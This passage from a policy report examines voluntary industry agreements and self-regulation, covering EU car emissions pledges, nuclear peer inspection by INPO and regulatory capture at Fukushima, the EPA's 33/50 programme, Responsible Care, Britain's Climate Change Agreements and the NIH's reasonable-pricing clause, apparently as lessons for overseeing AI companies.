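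The programme's design helps explain the gap. The National Research Council described 80 miles per gallon as a "stretch goal", a target that partners try for without promising to reach. The smog agreement had weakened the car makers' incentive to be first. The partnership reduced the cost of research, but that alone gave no company a reason to put the results on sale.

### Europe's promise of 140 grams

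The European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) committed its members to 140 grams by 2008, and Japanese and Korean car makers promised the same for 2009. European officials had always meant to close part of the gap with fuel-economy labels and taxes, so they never expected the industry to reach 120 grams alone. But the pledge also pushed back the date, since ACEA agreed only to study in 2003 whether it could move further toward 120 grams by 2012.

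In its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said it would propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress toward it. The threat was explicit, but the Commission would not carry it out if it was satisfied that factors beyond ACEA's control had caused the failure. It also promised to adjust the commitment in good faith if the assumptions behind it proved wrong.

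The target was also collective. No company had a figure of its own to meet, apart from offering some models at 120 grams or less by 2000. A maker of large cars could therefore leave most of the reductions to makers of small ones and still avoid legislation if the average met the target. The German energy agreement allowed the same kind of free-riding.

Just Auto reported that the starting point was 185 grams in 1995. The parties chose a year three years before the promise, which let the car makers count progress they had already made. ACEA was also to aim for 165 to 170 grams by 2003. A calculation from the pledge's own figures shows that the industry could meet this easy interim goal and still be far behind.

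| Period | Average yearly cut, in grams per kilometre |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 2003, to reach the interim range | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| 2003 to 2008, to get from that range to 140 grams | 5 to 6 |
| 1995 to 2008, to reach 140 grams at an even pace | 3.5 |
| 1995 to 2008, as it turned out | 2.4 |

To meet their target, car makers would have had to cut emissions at least twice as fast in the last five years as in the first eight. But emissions, which fell steeply in the late 1990s, hardly fell at all between 2001 and 2003. An EU official told Just Auto anonymously that the industry would narrowly miss its target, ending up at 145 to 148 grams. The official said this was "pretty common knowledge" within the Commission but politically incorrect to say.

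The Commission monitored progress jointly with ACEA, so the industry helped to check its own performance. In *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, the campaign group Transport & Environment complained that the official figures were regularly late. Delay mattered because the threat of a law depended on someone announcing that the industry was falling short of its pledge. The Commission, which had negotiated the pledge, may have been reluctant to announce this.

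In 2008 new cars in the EU emitted an average of 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). That was 13.5 grams above the target. The pledge required a 24% cut from 1995, but the actual cut was about 17%. The comparison is slightly unfair to ACEA because the 2008 figure includes Japanese and Korean cars, whose makers had an extra year to meet the target. Officials had also reduced earlier figures by 0.7% to allow for a change in the official test. The same correction would lower the 2008 average to about 152.4 grams, still 12.4 grams above the target.

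The pledge had some effect on what car makers sold. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the agreements, they were an important reason why more Europeans bought diesel cars, which burn less fuel per kilometre than petrol cars. It is harder to say how much of the 17% reduction the pledge caused, since some of the reduction came before it and diesel sales might have grown anyway.

In 2009 the European Union adopted a binding regulation on emissions from new cars. The European Commission wrote in its proposal that it wanted to give car makers incentives to invest in new technology. The pledge had given individual companies little such incentive, because the reward for extra effort, a few more years without a law, went to the whole industry.

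## Nuclear power: peer inspection in the United States and regulatory failure in Japan

A European car maker could leave the work of meeting the 140-gram target to its competitors. The utilities that ran American nuclear reactors had a stronger reason to make sure that everyone did their share. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction stopped the industry from expanding for more than thirty years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied nuclear power as a possible model for oil companies.

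A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own too. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, telling his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." One more accident at any reactor might have closed them all, whereas a Ford with a dirty exhaust did not threaten Chrysler's right to sell cars.

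Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that the threat of a shutdown was believable because a country can generate electricity in other ways. Banks have less reason to police each other, since governments consider banking essential and are unlikely to shut it down. The utilities were also tied financially. The blogger Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a plant's owner must pay after an accident, in effect made them each other's insurers.

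The compact was loose because no law created INPO. The government asked the industry to police itself and kept its own regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them.

### How the inspections work

Around 2010 the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and one or two on its report. It watched operators respond to simulated problems and looked at how managers found and corrected mistakes. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they were inspecting.

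INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president shows the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. About 40% of sites receive a 1, and most of the others a 2. The head of a company with a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates the companies with a 1 in front of all the guests. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the grades "hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

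Utilities also pay lower insurance premiums for sites with high grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage at the plant and interruptions to its output, and it can look at the grades in INPO's office. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source, which none had tried to do by 2011.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC. The two meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. James Ellis, INPO's president, acknowledged in a presentation on the institute's methods that self-regulation is not sufficient.

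INPO falls between an external audit and independent verification. This distinction also matters for the outside auditors of AI companies. No single utility can choose or dismiss its inspectors, but the utilities together pay for INPO, and their chief executives hold most of its board seats. The founders considered directors from outside the industry but decided that utilities would not accept such a board as legitimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

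### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that belonged to the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The table combines Pate's chronology with NRC records.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
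|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the company's two top executives | |
| January 1986 | Called standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5 | |
| April 1986 | Pate met the two executives privately | |
| June 1986 | | Imposed a $200,000 penalty and wrote to the chief executive |
| November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
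| March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Inspected again and lowered the grade to 5 | Rejected the company's view that the problems lay mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Pate wrote to the board, blaming senior management | |

Peer pressure alone had achieved little in 27 months. The oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving that grade. The NRC's penalty and private meetings did not solve the problem either.

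In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to management without success, then went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down a week later. The operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*.

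The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but the NRC's notice and Pate's letter both point to the tip-off. INPO had correctly identified weak management and poor discipline. However, Pate's chronology first mentions the sleeping when it reaches the shutdown, so his inspectors had probably missed it, as the NRC's had. Operators are unlikely to doze in front of a visiting team, whereas the engineers saw them on ordinary shifts.

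INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel objected that senior managers would not accept responsibility for what had happened. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO its internal interviews about the sleeping until Pate insisted. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

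Pate told the board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC later imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and proposed smaller fines for 33 operators. One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

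Taylor and Wolak say observers often cite Peach Bottom as the first proof that INPO could hold a utility to its recommendations. INPO did so only after the NRC had closed the plant. It contributed by tracing the plant's problems from the control room to company headquarters, which it could do because it had been inspecting the plant for years.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Researchers often measure reactor safety by counting unplanned shutdowns. Most begin with a scram, an emergency stop that puts extreme stress on equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Output had meanwhile risen from 63% of the maximum possible to 91%.

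Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility took part and there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare. The study of AT&T's patents did have a comparison group.

Experience explains some of the improvement. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) estimated the chance that a running reactor would stop unexpectedly, given how long it had already run without stopping. Taylor and Wolak report that the study found this risk had been falling at every plant since it opened, but fell faster after Three Mile Island. Experience alone would not explain the faster decline.

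But the government also tightened regulation after the accident, so we cannot use the timing to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. David and colleagues credit efforts led by the NRC. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently increased the intensity of NRC regulation. The risk of an unplanned stop fell most at the plants where it had been highest. We would expect this if poor grades embarrassed chief executives, but also if the NRC concentrated on the worst plants. Unusually bad results also tend to improve without any intervention.

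The later gains have still more possible causes. Between 1995 and about 2012, mergers and management contracts cut the number of companies operating reactors from 45 to 25, which put more plants under experienced operators. Some state regulators and new wholesale markets also began to reward owners for producing more electricity. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, while these changes were under way. INPO probably helped, since it gave utilities detailed advice and a strong reason to follow it, but nobody has measured how much it helped.

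A reactor can also have high output while it is unsafe. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, while the wholesale price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. Taylor and Wolak warn that such prices could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should be shut down. Doing so would improve both indicators until equipment failed.

### The case for and against secrecy

People who live near a reactor cannot find out its INPO grade. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO noticed problems in time or was lenient with a powerful member. Industry watchdogs often call INPO "the shadow regulator", according to the campaign group Nukewatch.

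INPO's defenders reply that inspectors and managers speak frankly only in private. INPO originally sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording so tactful that he concluded INPO was "pulling their punches". The chief executives were nervous about putting blunt criticism in writing. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis said this made discussions more open.

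Peach Bottom supports only part of this defence. Pate could tell the chief executive privately in January 1986 that the plant's standards were unacceptable, but this frankness did not change how the company behaved. His letter two years later carried more weight, partly because he wanted it to reach people who could raise the company's insurance costs or keep its plant closed. A compromise could keep a report confidential while the company fixes the problems, but send it to the regulator automatically if the company misses a deadline. INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems, but it decides which ones are serious enough.

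### Fukushima and the captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and the power companies' federation had captured the regulators. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later co-wrote a paper that attributes the disaster to collusion between the industry, government ministries and regulators.

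The commission's most damaging evidence was that TEPCO and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the main regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's grounds could cut off all its electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators had also decided that operators need not plan for a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

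The commission also condemned TEPCO's management. A follow-up inquiry, International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026), quotes the commission's description of a "manipulative" culture at a company that had a large influence on its regulators.

Some of these failures might have been honest mistakes, since officials may have thought such a large tsunami was too unlikely to plan for. The request for a justification is harder to excuse, because the companies were supplying the reasons for their own exemption. Together with TEPCO's influence over the agencies, the request is strong evidence of regulatory capture. This evidence does not prove that a tougher regulator would have prevented the accident, since TEPCO might not have finished new defences in the five years it had.

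In his introduction to the English edition of the report, Kurokawa described the disaster as "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as deference to authority. An essay published by GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy-policy site, objects that regulatory capture is not a Japanese invention. Kurokawa's explanation might lead other countries to conclude that they have nothing to learn from the case. Japan's regulator also had a conflict of interest that any government could create, because it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

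### Separating the promoter from the regulator

When one agency both promotes and regulates a technology, its two duties conflict. A safety rule that delays a reactor also delays the programme that ministers judge the agency by. If inspectors call a plant dangerous, they undermine the agency's assurances to the public that nuclear power is safe. Officials may become lenient even without bribes or improper pressure, because they succeed when the industry does.

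In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974. Congress gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to a separate agency whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. Japan made a similar change after Fukushima, when it moved regulation out of the economy ministry.

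American law also limits private influence over the NRC. The NRC must base licensing decisions on evidence from public hearings, and its commissioners may not discuss a pending case privately with one of the parties. AT&T negotiated its 1956 settlement under no such restriction. Taylor and Wolak note, however, that a wealthy company can still make hearings long and expensive for its opponents.

The split did not end complaints of capture. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of letting major safety problems drag on for years.

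In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. The NRC is legally separate from the plant's owner, but its senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the NRC had taken only a week to act on a report of sleeping operators.

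Congress has since moved the NRC's stated purpose a little closer to promotion. In 2024 it told the agency to rewrite its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy to society, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a regulator concerned only with accidents may ignore the pollution from coal and gas plants while a reactor waits for approval. But an official deciding whether to close a plant like Davis-Besse could also read the new mission as a reason to delay.

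## Industry agreements whose effects were measured: pollution, energy and public health

Unlike INPO, several agreements on pollution and energy did not include every similar firm, and researchers have used the nonmembers to estimate what members would have done without the agreement. This usually gives a better baseline than a past trend, but firms choose whether to join, and a firm that is about to replace its old machinery has more reason than most to promise an improvement. Unless researchers correct for this, they credit the agreement with changes that firms had already planned.

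### The 33/50 programme and the choice of a baseline

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It called the programme 33/50 after its goals of cutting releases to 33% below 1988 levels by the end of 1992 and 50% below by 1995. The agency wanted companies to prevent pollution at its source, by using less toxic substitutes and redesigning production, instead of treating the waste afterwards.

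The background threat was mostly bad publicity. Since 1987 American factories above a certain size had been required to report their toxic releases, so anyone could see which companies polluted most. After one advertisement singled out polluters, the firms it featured prominently went straight to the EPA and pledged to do better, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies had strong reasons to join, since members gained public recognition and could hope to avoid some legal liability and some of the cost of complying with mandatory rules.

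Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA officially denied rewarding members with fewer inspections, though they argue that an unspoken promise to do so might have been good policy. Mexico openly offered leniency through its Clean Industry Program, which lets a company that obtains a certificate delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

The goals of 33/50 made it easy to overstate what the programme achieved. The EPA launched it in 1991 but counted from 1988, so companies got credit for three years of cuts they had made before it existed. They probably made some of those cuts because they were embarrassed at having to publish their releases. Companies could also lower their reported releases by sending more waste to recyclers, a possibility raised in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006). Recycling may be better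 than dumping, but the EPA had asked companies to prevent waste at source.

The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured reduction. Suppose a factory released 100 tonnes of the listed chemicals in 1988, 80 tonnes when it joined in 1991, and 50 tonnes in 1995.

| Method of counting | Cut credited to the programme |
|---|---|
| Compare 1995 with 1988 | 50 tonnes |
| Start in 1991, when the factory joined | 30 tonnes |
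| Also leave out 8 tonnes that it began sending to recyclers | 22 tonnes |
| Also subtract the 18 tonnes that a similar factory outside the programme cut over the same years | 4 tonnes |

The factory met the 50% goal exactly, yet the programme accounts for less than a tenth of the reduction.

New laws can distort even the comparison between members and outsiders. Federal technology standards were due to apply from 2000, and some firms may have cut their releases early in preparation. The comparison removes the effect of such a law only if the law affects both groups equally. If members used more of a chemical that the law was about to restrict, their releases would fall faster for a reason unrelated to their promise. A careful researcher would therefore exclude that chemical from both groups' totals.

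*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect was weaker when the study recorded participation by company instead of by plant. This would happen if only some of a participating company's plants took part, because the inactive plants would dilute the average. The program therefore appears to have been more than symbolic, although its headline goals greatly overstate the reductions it could have caused.

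### Responsible Care and cover for poor performers

Responsible Care began as self-regulation by the American chemical industry, which wrote the programme without negotiating terms with the government. It is still useful here as a test of what promises achieve when nobody can punish a firm for breaking them.

The industry was responding to public anger. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who did not live near a plant made little distinction between companies. Nash studied such codes across several industries and found that trade associations impose them where the public thinks the industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

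In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production, or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

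Economists expect such a programme to suffer from **adverse selection**, meaning that poor performers join for cover. A company with a bad record gains the most from a respectable label, since outsiders can no longer easily tell it from a cleaner competitor. After an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Members may also relax once they have the label, because they are under less pressure. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation. Each company can therefore hope that the others will pay to prevent accidents.

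Supporters reasonably replied that INPO also relied on embarrassment, and that chemical executives met often enough to pressure laggards and teach them better methods. If the pressure and teaching worked, members should have improved faster than other chemical companies, and the heaviest polluters among them should have improved most.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. Without this step, the large companies that dominated Responsible Care would have looked dirty just because they made more chemicals.

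Members polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same branches, and they improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme began, so the acceleration came from companies outside it.

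The evidence that members improved more slowly is fairly weak. The difference disappeared when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company only with its own past, though that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

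King and Lenox found that heavy polluters were overrepresented among the programme's members, but this doesn't prove that they joined for cover. The first participants already belonged to the trade association when it made the programme compulsory, and many had joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying. Membership changes after 1990 are a better test, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. Even if nobody joined to deceive, the public could not rely on the label, because so many heavy polluters held it and any member could keep it without improving.

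The industry later strengthened the programme. Responding to this research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. The trade journalist Basta later described both compliance and auditing as mandatory. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

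Outside certification makes it harder for a company to claim progress it hasn't made. If the company chooses and pays the certifier, however, certification is still only an external audit. A company can also have an excellent, certified management system and pollute as much as before, unless the system sets an emissions target.

### Britain's Climate Change Agreements

In April 2001 the British government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. To protect energy-intensive industries from foreign competition, the government offered their plants an 80% discount on the levy if they signed a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for energy use or carbon emissions. The threat of having to pay the full levy was credible because other businesses were already paying it.

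The best study of the early years is *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014). Simply comparing plants that signed with plants that did not would have been misleading. Signing took money and effort, so it appealed most to large plants with big energy bills, and perhaps to plants that expected to use less energy anyway and could meet a target without trying.

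They got around this by using a quirk in the eligibility rules. At first a plant could sign only if it emitted certain pollutants covered by older environmental regulations, which had little to do with energy. A factory that made glass containers qualified, but one that recycled them did not, although both used a great deal of energy. Eligibility therefore worked a little like a lottery. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the levy, so a gap that opened afterwards probably came from the difference in tax.

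Ineligible plants cut their electricity use by about 6.9% more than eligible ones. But many eligible plants never signed, and some that looked ineligible in the data got the discount anyway, so eligibility changed the tax rate for only about three plants in ten. The full levy's effect on those plants must therefore have been roughly three times the average gap, and Martin and colleagues put it at 22.6%. Plants that paid the full levy saved far more electricity than plants that had promised to meet a target.

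The size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to more than 35%. The study found no clear difference in total energy use because its estimates for gas and coal were too imprecise. There is stronger evidence that full-tax plants spent a smaller share of their revenue on energy. The study found no measurable loss of jobs or output among those plants, and no sign that the tax made them more likely to close. This weakens the case for the discount, which cost the government about £366 million in 2003.

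These results compare the agreements with a tax, not with doing nothing. The agreements could have saved some energy and still done worse than the full levy. But there are good reasons to think that the early targets demanded very little:

- The government expected the agreements to improve energy efficiency by 11% between 2000 and 2010, compared with 4.8% without them. Other official forecasts of improvement without the agreements were as high as 9.5% or 11.5%.
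- By 2002 the industries reported almost twice the annual carbon savings that they were supposed to reach in 2010, partly because steel production had fallen sharply.
- More than two-thirds of the industries chose a starting year before 2000, and some went back to 1990, so that earlier savings counted.
- A plant that missed its own target kept the discount if its industry as a whole succeeded. About 250 plants or groups of plants benefited from this in 2004.

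The last rule allowed free-riding, much as the European car makers' collective target did. The companies also knew their own costs much better than the government did, and had no reason to reveal during negotiations how cheaply they could save energy.

Some economists defended the agreements. Ekins and Etheridge argued in 2006 that signing one made managers measure their energy use and notice cheap savings they had overlooked. They concluded that the package therefore saved more carbon than a full tax would have. This is plausible, because a tax does not show managers where the waste is. However, Martin and colleagues point out that the argument relies on official savings figures, which may be too high because the baseline behind them was too pessimistic.

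### Why a later evaluation reached the opposite result

The government replaced the scheme in 2013 and commissioned an evaluation from consultants and academics. *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), published by the business and energy ministry (BEIS), found that sites with agreements used less electricity than similar sites that paid the full levy.

| | Martin and colleagues | BEIS |
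|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2001 to 2004, compared with earlier years | 2013 to 2016, compared with 2011 and 2012 |
| Discount on the electricity levy | 80% | 90% |
| If a plant missed its target | It kept the discount if its industry met the overall target, or it could buy emission allowances | It paid a fixed fee for each unit of excess emissions |
| Difference in electricity use | Full-tax plants cut 22.6% more | Agreement sites used 4.1% less in the original industries and 11.4% less in industries admitted later for high energy use |

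The second scheme was probably tougher. In the first, 88% of plants or groups met their targets in the opening period and 99% by the third. In the second, just over half did so without paying the fee or drawing on savings carried over from earlier years. Some participants said the fee had encouraged them to act.

But the two studies also measured different things. By 2011 the agreement sites had spent ten years with easy targets and a large discount, while the others had paid the full levy. If the levy had already pushed those other sites to make the cheapest savings, the agreement sites had more of these savings left to make. The second scheme may therefore have only helped its members catch up. In the evaluation's statistical report, BEIS acknowledges that its method assumes the first scheme had affected members about as much as the levy affected other sites. Martin and colleagues' results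 suggest otherwise, at least up to 2004.

BEIS also left out sites that had relied heavily on paying the fee, because it judged that the scheme had little influence on them. This removed about 30% of the agreement sites in the original industries. The exclusion makes the scheme look better, because an agreement has failed to change behaviour at a site that pays instead of saving energy. An average that included those sites would probably be lower than 4.1%.

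A 2014 change in the tax law came closer to showing what happens when sites have neither a tax nor a target. The government exempted many metal and mineral processes from the levy, and some sites left the scheme as a result. They then used 3.9% more electricity than sites that stayed, but their sales also rose by 7.7% compared with the others, and their electricity use per pound of sales did not change significantly. They may have used more electricity mainly because they were producing more, rather than because they had left the agreements.

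The evaluation also asked participants that had taken steps to save energy what they would have done if they had paid the full levy. Of these, 49% said they would have taken the same steps on the same scale and at the same time, 20% would have taken them later or on a smaller scale, 24% would have taken only some of them, and 6% would have done nothing. Companies might exaggerate the scheme's influence to keep their discount, but staff may also have forgotten why the company made a change years earlier.

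BEIS estimated the total saving at 1.2 to 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, or 1 to 2% of the energy the agreements covered. Official progress reports are much more favourable. Agriland's *CCA scheme sees a 13.3% reduction in emissions from businesses* gives the Environment Agency's figure for 2019 and 2020, which has no comparison group and includes the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many factories cut production.

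Most participants (92%) told BEIS they were likely to stay in the scheme, and the evaluation put their combined net benefit at £185 million to £450 million a year. The UK government has since approved a new phase, with targets from January 2026 to the end of 2030 and discounts until March 2033. It chose the 2026 start over January 2025 after companies asked for more time to prepare. The discounts cost taxpayers £310 million a year, according to Current News' *Government confirms six-year extension of Climate Change Agreements scheme*.

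### Food pledges in England

The Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011 is harder to evaluate than any of these energy or pollution schemes. A food company that changes a recipe usually sells the new version across the country, so there are no unaffected shops to compare with. People also change what they eat because of prices, fashion and advertising. One alternative is to check whether each company, before signing, was already doing what it pledged to do.

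Eastmure found that powerful companies helped shape the deal and could carry on as usual. This suggests that the compact had little substance, but it is not a measure of any change in diet or health. A pledge might still have helped a little if it gave a company's own nutritionists a stronger argument for a change they already wanted.

### A stricter bargain in Denmark

Denmark's energy agreements offered much the same exchange as Britain's but required more of firms. Each firm had to make the savings identified in its own audit, so it could not rely on other companies to meet its target or count savings made before it signed. The Dutch chemical covenant also made it hard for companies to rely on one another, because each had its own plan.

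A 2002 study by Bjorner and Jensen found that the Danish agreements improved energy efficiency, as their design would lead us to expect. But Martin and colleagues suggest that part of the contrast with Britain may come from the research method. The Danish study did not fully correct for firms' reasons for signing. A firm that already planned to replace an old boiler the following year could sign, collect the tax relief and then be counted as a success. The auditors could identify worthwhile savings but could not tell which ones the firm would have made anyway.

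## Vaccines: public money, prices and shared supply

Denmark and Britain paid for their energy agreements by giving up tax revenue. In medicine, governments often pay more directly, by funding early research, sometimes paying for clinical trials, and buying much of the finished product. This gives them good grounds to ask for benefit-sharing terms, such as a price limit or a reserved share of supply. But companies want to settle these terms before they invest, when nobody knows whether the product will work or what it will be worth.

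### The reasonable-pricing clause

In 1987 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began selling AZT, the first drug found to hinder HIV, for $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), had helped to develop the drug, and its price angered the public and Congress. In 1989 NIH and its parent agency responded by adding a reasonable-pricing clause to their model agreements with companies.

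The clause covered exclusive licences to inventions by government scientists. NIH could ask a company for confidential evidence of a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. But the model licence protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and barred the government from setting prices. NIH (1994), a report by two advisory panels, records the complaint that the clause had no standard for judging a price and no penalty for an unreasonable one. Without a standard, companies could not predict what the government would accept.

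About ten companies refused to sign agreements that contained the clause. NIH scientists told the panels that some kinds of collaboration had become difficult or impossible to negotiate. BioWorld reported that the July 1994 panel, which drew heavily on industry and NIH staff, advised dropping the clause as a standard feature. The September panel, which had more patient and consumer advocates, could not agree on a single remedy. Many of its members preferred an "accessibility plan", in which a company would explain how patients could get the product.

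NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause in April 1995. He argued that it was driving companies away without helping the public, and that a product has to exist before anyone can worry about its price. In the announcement, NIH counted 237 joint research agreements since 1987 and only six resulting products. No company held an exclusive licence to any of the six, so the agreements had produced almost no evidence on whether the clause could lower prices. Officials did examine some prices, and Love (2024), in *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access*, lists a negotiation over the AIDS drug ddI and a decision on the cancer drug Taxol. NIH returned to the idea of access plans in that 2024 proposal.

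### Did the clause drive companies away?

Opponents of price conditions still cite the clause as a warning. In 2021 the group Conservatives for Property Rights pointed out that cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) fell from 42 in 1989 to an average of 32 over the next six years, then jumped to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, replied that most of this jump came from a new type of agreement, the "materials" CRADA. NIH began signing these in 1996, and they resembled an older contract for transferring research materials. The table uses the yearly figures from Love (2021), *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*.

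| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 42 | none | 42 |
| 1990 to 1995, yearly average | 32 | none | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1996 to 2001, yearly average | 41 | 83 | 124 |

The number of standard agreements rose somewhat in the six years after the repeal. But NIH's average budget was about 60% larger than in the previous six years, so the number of agreements per dollar fell.

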